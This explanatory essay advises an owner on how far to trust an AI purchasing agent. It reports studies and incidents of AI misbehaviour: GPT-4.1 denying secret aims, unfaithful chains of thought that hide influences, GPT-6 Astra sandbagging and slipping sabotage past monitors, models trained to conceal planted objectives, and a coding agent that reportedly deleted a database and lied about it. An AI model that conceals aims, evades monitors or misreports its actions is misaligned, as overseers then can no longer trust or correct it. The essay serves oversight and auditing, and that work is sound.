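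A promise is easier to judge when it is specific and has a deadline and someone to enforce it. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general as part of its corporate restructuring. It required the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to appoint, within a year, one more director who didn't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site hostile to OpenAI, complains that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the company in this way, but it concedes that the appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 met the requirement about six weeks early.

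Few safety promises are that specific. Other companies have also weakened theirs. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company a grade above C+ in its latest safety index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

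### How soon companies report incidents

An incident involving OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal occurred in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the incident and between ten days and about six weeks after the company knew.

These two delays call for different remedies. If OpenAI first learned of the incident in August, it needed better monitoring to find out sooner. Once it knew, it could have told the government immediately and sent the details later. A company may reasonably want to establish the facts before making a public statement, but the people affected need a warning early enough to look for damage.

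The owner should therefore ask the vendor how it would notice a wrong payment and how soon it would tell her. If the agent paid a fraudster, the bank might be able to recover the money the next day, but almost certainly couldn't months later.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare vendors. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and failure, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them or that more people report failures. Similarly, a vendor that discloses 12 incidents may be safer than one that discloses none because it has never looked for any.

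### O'Neill's objection to transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that publishing more information would make anyone more trustworthy. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Transparency removes secrecy, but a company can still deceive people in public documents. Staff who know that outsiders will read everything they write may choose their words more carefully or leave out the awkward parts. The public also gets more information than it can sort or assess. O'Neill wanted people to place their trust well, which sometimes means trusting less.

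The index is open to this objection because a company can earn points by publishing documents that few customers will read. Publishing good evidence doesn't always earn trust. An opinion piece in IPS Journal gives the example of genetically modified food. About 88% of the scientists in one survey regarded it as safe, but by 2014 only 37% of Americans did. The piece argues that most people can't evaluate such evidence, so they rely on their confidence in the companies and regulators.

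The usual argument is that disclosure works when someone else can check it and a bad result carries a penalty. Los Angeles County, for example, began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. An inspector decides the grade, and customers who see a C can eat elsewhere. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the health data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness, so this often-cited example is weaker than it once seemed. But the grades do have an independent inspector and a penalty, which most AI disclosures lack.

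O'Neill would accept much of this reply. In a 2013 talk, she described a shop that takes back any socks she doesn't like without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A vendor could do the same by agreeing to refund any order that breaks the purchasing agent's contract. The owner could understand that offer without knowing anything about language models, and a vendor whose agent often failed could hardly afford to make it.

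### Voluntary checks and legal ones

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI developer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. They may see problems that the company would never put in a published report. But unless the terms prevent it, a company that volunteers for such checks can choose the evaluators, restrict what they see and end the arrangement. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

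The European Union's checks are binding, so a developer can't withdraw from them by rewriting its policy. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These checks will help the owner only indirectly, because the Commission is unlikely to investigate why one firm overpaid for paper.

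Illinois law requires outside audits. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can see, and whether the public learns of bad results. An auditor who needs the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient, even when the law requires the audit.

NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that President Trump's new AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force threatened consequences for companies that don't, but it didn't specify any, so a company can't weigh the penalty for staying silent against the embarrassment of reporting an incident.

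Nadella advises companies that deploy advanced AI not to rely only on the makers' assurances. He recommends independent audits and unalterable records of the agents' actions. This is good advice for the owner, even though Microsoft stands to gain from it because it sells AI infrastructure and its own models as well as using other companies' models.

The columnist Steve Dempsey, in The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS was a Glastonbury*, doubts that traditional regulation can work for AI. Inspectors can crash-test a car, but an AI system may behave differently on two occasions under identical conditions. This makes the system's behaviour hard to certify, but it is less of a problem for checks on the company, because inspectors can still find out who the company took money from, what it promised and when it reported an incident.

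### A legal duty of loyalty

The fiduciary duty that Schneier proposed for companies that run AI assistants goes further than disclosure, because it would forbid some of the conduct that the owner is trying to uncover. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that such duties go back to the Code of Hammurabi and apply when someone hires an agent to do a task. The agent often has more expertise or power than the person who hired it, so the law requires the agent to act with loyalty and care. People can't give properly informed consent to a complex system they don't understand, and a duty of loyalty partly makes up for that.

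English law is already strict about secret commissions. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a company acted for the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while taking a €10 million fee from the seller, without properly telling the buyers. The Supreme Court ruled that the company held the fee on trust for the buyers. If the vendor owed the owner the same duty, she could claim the £10 it received from Northgate on each £500 order.

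The vendor probably doesn't currently owe the owner that duty. A firm that sells software doesn't automatically become its customer's legal agent, even if it calls its product an agent. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy repeats a similar warning from the law professor Nita Farahany about medical advice: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn’t." The owner could ask the vendor to accept the duty in their contract, though a large vendor might refuse to negotiate with a small firm.

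Even a good fiduciary law would leave some problems unsolved. Someone would still have to discover the commission. A vendor with thousands of customers couldn't always put each of them first, since two firms might both want the last boxes of cheap toner. A duty of care might require the vendor to look for preferences its agent had picked up in training, but it couldn't guarantee that the vendor would find them.

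### Questions for the purchasing agent's supplier

The owner should put these questions to the vendor in writing, and ask for the important answers to become terms of the contract.

1. *Do you, or any company connected with you, receive money or other benefits from suppliers, marketplaces or payment companies?* She can ask Northgate the same thing and see whether the answers match. She could also ask for a statement from the vendor's accountants. She can't rule out a payment through a company that nobody mentions.
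2. *What instructions does the agent work under?* The vendor can show her the system prompt, but she can't confirm that it is the one in use. A dated copy would at least give her something to hold the vendor to if the real one turned out to be different.
3. *Which model does the agent use, and how much notice will we get before you change it?* She can check this if the agent records the model version with every order and the developer publishes its changes. Otherwise she has to take the vendor's word for it.
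4. *Who outside your company has tested the agent, who paid them, and what were they not allowed to see?* She can ask the testers directly, and should get the report from them instead of from the salesman.
5. *What has gone wrong for other customers, and how soon did you tell them?* She can ring some of them, preferably ones she has found herself. A confidence trickster would also be happy to supply a list of phone numbers.
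6. *Can we keep a copy of every offer the agent considered, along with its orders and payments?* She can verify this during the trial by looking at the file. If the £46 paper is missing, she can search for it and ask why the agent didn't find it.
7. *Will you refund any order that breaks our contract, and hand over any commission you received on it?* She can read the terms before she signs. She won't know whether the vendor pays promptly until she makes a claim, but its other customers may.
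8. *Has training left the agent with a preference for any supplier that nobody intended?* An honest vendor can describe how it looked for one and what it found. It can't be sure that there isn't one, so if it answers with a flat no, the owner should be more doubtful about its other answers too.

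## Judging what a system says about itself

The owner could also ask the purchasing agent whether it favours Northgate. It would probably answer within seconds that it doesn't, and politely describe how it compares suppliers. If a human buyer answered so readily, she would have some reason to believe him, because lying is hard work for him, he has a lot to lose if she catches him, and she knows from experience how guilty people behave. Each of these reasons is much weaker for a language model.

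### Why frank answers come cheap

When a language model explains why it placed an order, it works out a likely explanation from the text in its context. It could explain an order it never placed just as fluently, so a good explanation is little evidence of the real reason.

But the owner can test the agent's consistency in a way few employees would put up with. She can ask about the same order in twenty separate conversations, as long as the agent carries no memory from one to the next. If it says it chose for fast delivery in one and for thicker paper in another, its explanations probably don't describe what produced the choice. If all twenty match, she has learned less, because the answers all come from the same model and could repeat the same mistake.

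Training is the closest thing the agent has to a penalty for lying, since a developer can mark down false answers and so make them rarer. But the developer can mark down only the falsehoods it detects, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that training can also accidentally reward pleasing answers.

A user's experience of judging people helps least here, because the model learned to write partly from the apologies and patient explanations of honest people. It can therefore produce the usual signs of honesty whether or not what it says about itself is true.

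### What happened when researchers asked about a secret aim

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a case very close to the owner's. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a second one, which they told it to keep secret. In one task it had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive. When they asked it afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one.

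Li and colleagues then trained the model further. They took 385 school-level questions and wrote two short conversations for each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of these 770 examples mentioned secret aims, but the retrained model admitted to almost all of its secret aims and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. When pressed for details, it revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. The training made the model more candid about its secret aims, but it still pursued them about as successfully as before.

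The original GPT-4.1 denied having a secret aim whenever it had one, so its denials were worthless as evidence. A denial from the retrained version would be strong evidence that it had no such aim. The owner couldn't tell these denials apart by reading them, so she would need to know whether anyone had tested the denials of the model she was using.

The wording of the question also mattered. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because buying overpriced flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful. The owner should therefore ask the agent whether it has instructions to prefer a supplier rather than whether it is harming the firm.

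The training also made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. A purchasing agent needs to refuse when a member of staff tells it to ignore the spending limit, so a vendor might reasonably hesitate to use this training.

In these experiments, the model's instructions always contained the secret aim. Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn in training to pursue an aim it can't put into words. Their method therefore looks more useful for exposing a vendor's deal with Northgate than for finding a preference nobody chose.

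### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading these steps can feel like reading someone's private notes. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be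 longer than the faithful ones, so treating detail as a sign of honesty would have misled a reader.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. He told the model in one hint that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, in another that it had given that answer in an earlier conversation, and in a third that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer on 10,276 of the 35,856 questions with hints.

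On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged an answer presented as their own earlier one only 35.5% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the model being tested acknowledged *depending* on the hint in its reasoning, which gave 53.9% for the professor. A less strict method, which accepted almost any mention of him, gave 97.3%. The purchasing agent could likewise mention that Northgate is a "preferred partner" and then justify the order by Northgate's delivery times. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier score. Young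 thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have changed.

The owner may not see the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, since someone who asks for A, B, C or D hasn't asked where the answer came from. But the gap shows how much a user can miss if the product displays only the answer.

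The owner can use these rates to work out how reassuring it is when the reasoning mentions no improper influence. If an uninfluenced agent never reports one, then:

odds of a hidden influence after silence = odds before × (1 − disclosure rate)

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an improper influence is steering the agent. The agent's silence would lower her estimate to about 23% if it disclosed influences as often as Young's average model, but only to 43% if it disclosed them as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

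Even this is probably too optimistic for a preference that came from training, because in these experiments the hint was in the question, where the model could point to it. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for using the hints, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. He also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. A line on a web page recommending Northgate would look like a helpful hint.

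Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Some researchers argue that a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour often enough to be worth monitoring, even if it doesn't fully describe what the model is doing. The Hugging Face investigators learned most of what they know about the agents' motives from such text. If the purchasing agent wrote that it was splitting an order to get under the limit, the owner would be foolish to ignore it, but she can't assume the agent would always write this down.

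### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

The chain of thought may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

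OpenAI emphasises that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes a longer OpenAI document saying that the company's standard tests also show a decline in monitorability. OpenAI ran tests both with and without pressure on the model to hide things. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's description of the decline as "substantial".

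OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging if the flags were based on what the models did. If the monitor also relied on their written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

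Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts also worry about Astra's design, a *looped Transformer*. Such a model can pass its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily saying that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

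This affects the owner whenever the vendor changes the model. If her staff rely on reading the agent's reasoning to catch mistakes, an update could weaken that check without changing anything they see on their screens. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

### Looking for an aim without taking the model's word

One way to test such methods is to plant an aim in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automatic scoring program would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. For example, the model believed that the program gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

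Four teams then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the aim. With so few teams, luck or skill may explain part of the difference, but the owner, like the fourth team, can only talk to the model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the game. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess and had an AI agent investigate them, giving it different tools in different runs. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

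Ordinary conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58%. That tool used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. The continuations sometimes revealed what the target had learned about itself in training. But the results varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the target. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

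The arithmetic for silent reasoning also applies to an audit that finds nothing. If an owner began with a 50% estimate that a model had a hidden problem, a clean result from an audit that succeeds 22.2% of the time would lower her estimate only to about 44%. If the audit succeeded 58% of the time, her estimate would fall to 30%. So a vendor that says it audited its model and found nothing has told her very little unless it also says how often its method finds a problem that is there.

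Sheshadri and colleagues also tested *interpretability* tools, which examine the calculations inside a model instead of the text it produces. One model was critical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs through conversation, but in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity into recognisable topics. With some tools that needed no access to the model's internals, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 runs. Overall, interpretability tools helped a little with the easier models and slightly hindered the investigator with the harder ones.

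Investigators need to check a model's admissions of fault as well as its denials. One of these tools adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but using it cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and led the investigator to pursue them.

Interpretability looks more promising for a narrower question, such as whether a hint influenced an answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, simple programs that learn to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as another AI model could by reading all of its reasoning afterwards. Probes applied after the model had finished its reasoning did better. This suggests that the written reasoning leaves out some of what led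 to the answer. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each point in its reasoning, to locate where the stated reasoning departs from the calculation. These methods require access to the model's internals, so the developer, or an outsider given access by the developer, would have to use them on the owner's behalf.

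A planted aim is probably easier to find than one that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that adding a behaviour with a short, specific course of training changes only a small part of the model, in a way that tools can detect. An aim that developed over the whole of a model's training could be more spread out. Investigators looking for a planted aim also know that it exists, and someone can tell them whether they are right. An auditor examining the purchasing agent has neither advantage, because it may have no hidden aim at all.

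Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have a method that also works on some behaviours that nobody planted. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small share of the adjustable settings, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily, much as someone who spoke French as a child relearns it faster than a beginner. They measure this by the ratio

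R = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after unrestricted training

An R score near 1 means that a little training was almost enough. Other researchers had discovered that a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes falsely claimed to have run computer code, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the settings, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

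An auditor could try this on the model behind the purchasing agent, training one copy on examples of favouring Northgate and another on examples of favouring a different supplier. If the first copy learned much faster, the model probably favoured Northgate already. But someone has to suspect Northgate first, because the auditor must supply the examples. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

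### How people read the signs

The owner's staff will form an opinion of the agent long before anyone audits it, and the vendor's description may influence them more than they realise. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had people use the same mental health support chatbot, but told some that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. People who thought it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

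The experiment's 310 participants were more willing to believe good things about the chatbot than bad. About 88% of those told it was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. Because people partly chose what to believe, their ratings may also reflect how friendly they found the conversation. Still, a vendor's brochure could affect what staff say when an owner asks them how well the agent performs.

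People treat AI as a social agent even without marketing that encourages them to. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people apply social rules to machines and form impressions of their personalities. In one experiment, participants thought it was natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", although philosophers such as Ryan may be right that the first sentence is a mistake.

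Everett and colleagues also report mixed evidence on whether people trust an AI system more when they can see how it works. An honest vendor might therefore gain little goodwill by opening its agent to inspection, while a rival could gain more by giving its agent a pleasant voice.

People don't always trust a more human-like system more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, using a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% rated it at least somewhat human-like and 75% at least somewhat conscious. But when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned how well the conversation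 flowed or how fast it replied.

In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to one of four versions. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response times and asked friendly questions. People rated it about 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, and they sent it more messages. But in a game with real rewards, where people could entrust up to 100 points to the version they had talked to, they gave almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest.

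Human-like design led people in Brazil to say they trusted AI more. In Japan, a version with a human-like appearance and style but no extra warmth led people to say they trusted it less. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each version was tested with about 100 people per country.

The overall result on trust is more solid, but it comes from short conversations with little at stake. Everett and colleagues also point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is hard to interpret how people play such games with one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did the work at Google Research, and Google has a commercial interest in chatbots that people enjoy talking to. Their results count against assuming that friendliness makes everyone more gullible, but they don't show that a friendly purchasing agent would be harmless after a year of routine orders.

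### Sorting the agent's statements

For anything the agent writes, the owner can ask whether it would probably have written the same thing if it weren't true. The agent would often deny having a preference whether or not it had one, so she learns little from the denial. It would have much less reason to report a changed bank account if nothing had changed, so that report is better evidence.

| What the agent writes | How the firm should treat it | How to check it |
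|---|---|---|
| "I have stopped because the supplier's bank details have changed." | As a warning to act on at once | Ring the supplier on a number already on file |
| "My instructions say to prefer Northgate." | As good evidence, though the agent could be wrong | Ask the vendor for the dated system prompt |
| "I compared four suppliers." | As a claim to verify | Look for four offers in the saved records |
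| "I paid £500 on Tuesday." | As a claim to verify | Look at the bank statement |
| "I chose Northgate because it delivers faster." | As a possible explanation | Change the delivery times in a trial and see whether the choice changes |
| "I don't favour any supplier." | As no evidence, unless someone has tested this version's denials | Compare its choices over many orders |

The records of offers and payments should come from the supplier, the bank or a separate logging program. If the agent writes them, they are just more statements by the agent. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a customer's live database and then lied about it when the customer asked.

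The claim about delivery is the most useful one to test during the trial because it implies a prediction. Suppose Northgate delivers in one day and the £46 supplier in three. The owner can give the agent a practice order with those times swapped. If it switches to the £46 paper, delivery probably did matter. If it keeps buying from Northgate and now praises the quality of the paper, she should stop asking it for reasons and take the order history to the vendor.

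## Working out how much evidence is enough

The owner learns more from a long order history than from anything the purchasing agent writes about itself, but she has to decide how long a history she needs. She can't wait for certainty, since even her old buyer made mistakes. She also can't follow the calculations behind each choice of toner, so her confidence has to come from evidence outside the system.

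### Relying on something nobody can inspect

Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this kind of reliance in *Grounds for Trust*, which is about computer simulations. Simulations have a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys called *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a large simulation has too many steps for anyone to check in a lifetime. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any simulations.

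Their answer was computational reliabilism, which Durán has since extended to AI. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

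On Goldman's theory, a person can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. That would be no use to the owner, because she has to decide before she knows. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for reasons to think that the process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics behind it, and validation compares its results with the world. The owner could check that the agent adds delivery charges properly, and that the toner it orders fits the printer.
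- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether several different models give the same result. The owner could give the same order to agents built on different language models.
- *A history of successes and failures.* For the owner, this is the order history.
- *Expert knowledge.* This is weak evidence on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Strict verification suits a simulation, which has equations that the program is supposed to solve. There is no equation for choosing a sensible brand of toner, so the owner has to depend mostly on validation and the history. Durán and Pozzi warn of "the tyranny of the few", where each indicator may have too much influence on the verdict because only a few are available.

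### What one serious mistake does to a good record

Humphreys objected to this approach on the grounds that one rare mistake, such as telling a cancer patient that she is healthy, can be bad enough for people to stop considering a system reliable, even if its success rate barely changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this objection seriously.

On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but the new rocket flew differently, and the software tried to store a value for its horizontal velocity in a space too small for it. The software's success on Ariane 4 did not show that it would work on Ariane 5.

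Durán replies that people should first find out whether a serious error was random or systematic. An error that recurs when they run the program again under similar conditions is very probably systematic. They should then check whether an indicator they relied on was inadequate, like a test on bare faces for a program that later has to recognise people in masks, or whether an indicator was missing. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had considered that possibility when judging whether the system was reliable.

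This advice is useful after an accident, but it doesn't fully answer Humphreys. An agent that pays the wrong account once in 200 orders will usually get the order right on a second attempt. The mistake then looks like bad luck on Durán's test, and it may be, but the firm has still lost the money.

The theory gives no figure for how much of this bad luck the owner can accept. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise it for not specifying how reliable a process has to be, and argue that the standard should rise with the stakes. In a well-known example they use, someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays can reasonably drive past the Friday queue if a late deposit would mean a small fine. If a late deposit would be disastrous, she ought to check the opening hours, even though her memory is just as good.

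Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes change what the owner knows or only what she should do. She doesn't need to settle that question, because she only has to decide whether to check an order.

### When checking stops paying for itself

A check costs £2 in staff time. A wrong order sometimes costs the firm the full £500, but often the supplier takes the goods back or the firm finds a use for them. Suppose the average loss is £250.

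If the agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong, leaving an order unchecked costs the firm *p* × £250 on average. Checking is worth the money as long as this is more than £2, so the break-even error rate is:

p = cost of a check ÷ loss from a wrong order = £2 ÷ £250 = 0.8%

If a check costs £2 and a wrong order costs £250, the owner breaks even on checking when the agent gets one order in 125 wrong. An agent that gets 3% of orders wrong would cost her an average of £7.50 per unchecked order, so she should keep paying for checks. An agent that gets 0.1% wrong would cost her an average of 25p per unchecked order, so she would be spending £2 on each check to save 25p.

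The calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake. If staff catch only 80% of them, each check prevents less and the break-even rate rises to 1%. If staff approve whatever the agent proposes, each check still costs £2 but catches nothing. Schmidt and Blatt point out that reliability depends on the person reading the result as well as on the machine. When a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a beginner may see no room for doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

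The threshold also doesn't depend on whether the agent is better than a person. If the old buyer got 2% of his orders wrong, an agent that gets 1% wrong is an improvement, but checking its orders is still worth £2.

### How many clean orders are enough

Call an order *clean* if it breaks none of the terms in the agent's contract. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and its orders are independent, the chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The owner wants a run so long that an agent at her threshold would have less than a 5% chance of managing it:

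(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the statistical *rule of three*, if *n* trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A bound of 0.8% therefore requires about 375 orders without an error, or 373 by the exact formula.

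The £5,000 weekly limit allows ten orders a week at the average price, so this takes about 37 weeks. The checks cost £746, but she would have paid that even if she had never considered stopping.

The trial can continue after an error, but it has to be longer. She needs about 590 orders to get the same bound with one error, and 785 with two. She should decide in advance how many orders to examine and how many errors to allow. If she keeps going until she sees 373 orders in a row without an error, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

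Good agents will also often fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.4%, half the threshold, would complete 373 orders without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail nearly a third of the time. So an error during the trial means the owner can't yet rule out a rate above 0.8%, but it doesn't show that the agent's rate is that high.

She could reasonably accept less evidence. If she starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after *n* clean orders the chance that the next one goes wrong is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). That chance falls to 0.8% after 123 orders, so an owner who cared only about the average cost could stop checking there. But her starting assumption would be little more than a guess, and once she stops checking she may not notice that she was wrong. The 95% standard gives her some protection against both problems,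 but it requires about 250 more checks.

Larger losses call for much longer trials. With checks still at £2 and ten orders a week, the figures are:

| Average loss from a wrong order | Break-even error rate | Clean orders needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250 | 0.8% | 373 | 37 weeks |
| £500 | 0.4% | 748 | 75 weeks |
| £1,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 | almost 3 years |
| £25,000 | 0.008% | about 37,400 | 72 years |

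The last row might describe a firm that places £50,000 orders and loses half the price when one goes wrong. Spending 72 years to find out whether it could save £2 per order by skipping the check would be foolish. A proper check on such an order might well cost £50 rather than £2, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,500 clean orders, but the firm would probably still do better to keep checking.

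### Why an impressive demonstration isn't enough

An error rate below 0.8% means the agent succeeds on more than 99.2% of orders. A salesman's demonstration shows that an agent *can* do the job, which is a much weaker claim.

The nonprofit METR measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, it put this at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For an 80% success rate, the length fell to about 27 minutes. METR has since revised its method, and newer models can do longer tasks, but even an 80% success rate would be too low for an AI that does a firm's buying.

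METR gets both figures by fitting a curve to the model's results. Extending the same curve to 99.2% would give tasks of about five seconds, which mainly shows that the curve shouldn't be extended that far. Ordering paper is also simpler and more repetitive than most of METR's tasks, so the agent may do far better on it. But the owner can't work out the agent's error rate on easy orders from its success on hard problems, so the owner has to count its mistakes on actual orders.

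Errors also add up over the steps of an order. Suppose the agent has to get ten things right, from reading the stock level to entering the bank details, and any mistake makes the order fail. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, about 1% of its orders will fail. To keep failures under 0.8%, it has to get each step right about 99.92% of the time.

### A clean record that never tested for bias

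Even if all 373 orders were clean, the owner might not learn whether the agent favours Northgate. Suppose Northgate pays for favourable treatment but sells only paper. If the agent bought only toner and cleaning supplies during the trial, an honest agent and a biased one would produce the same record.

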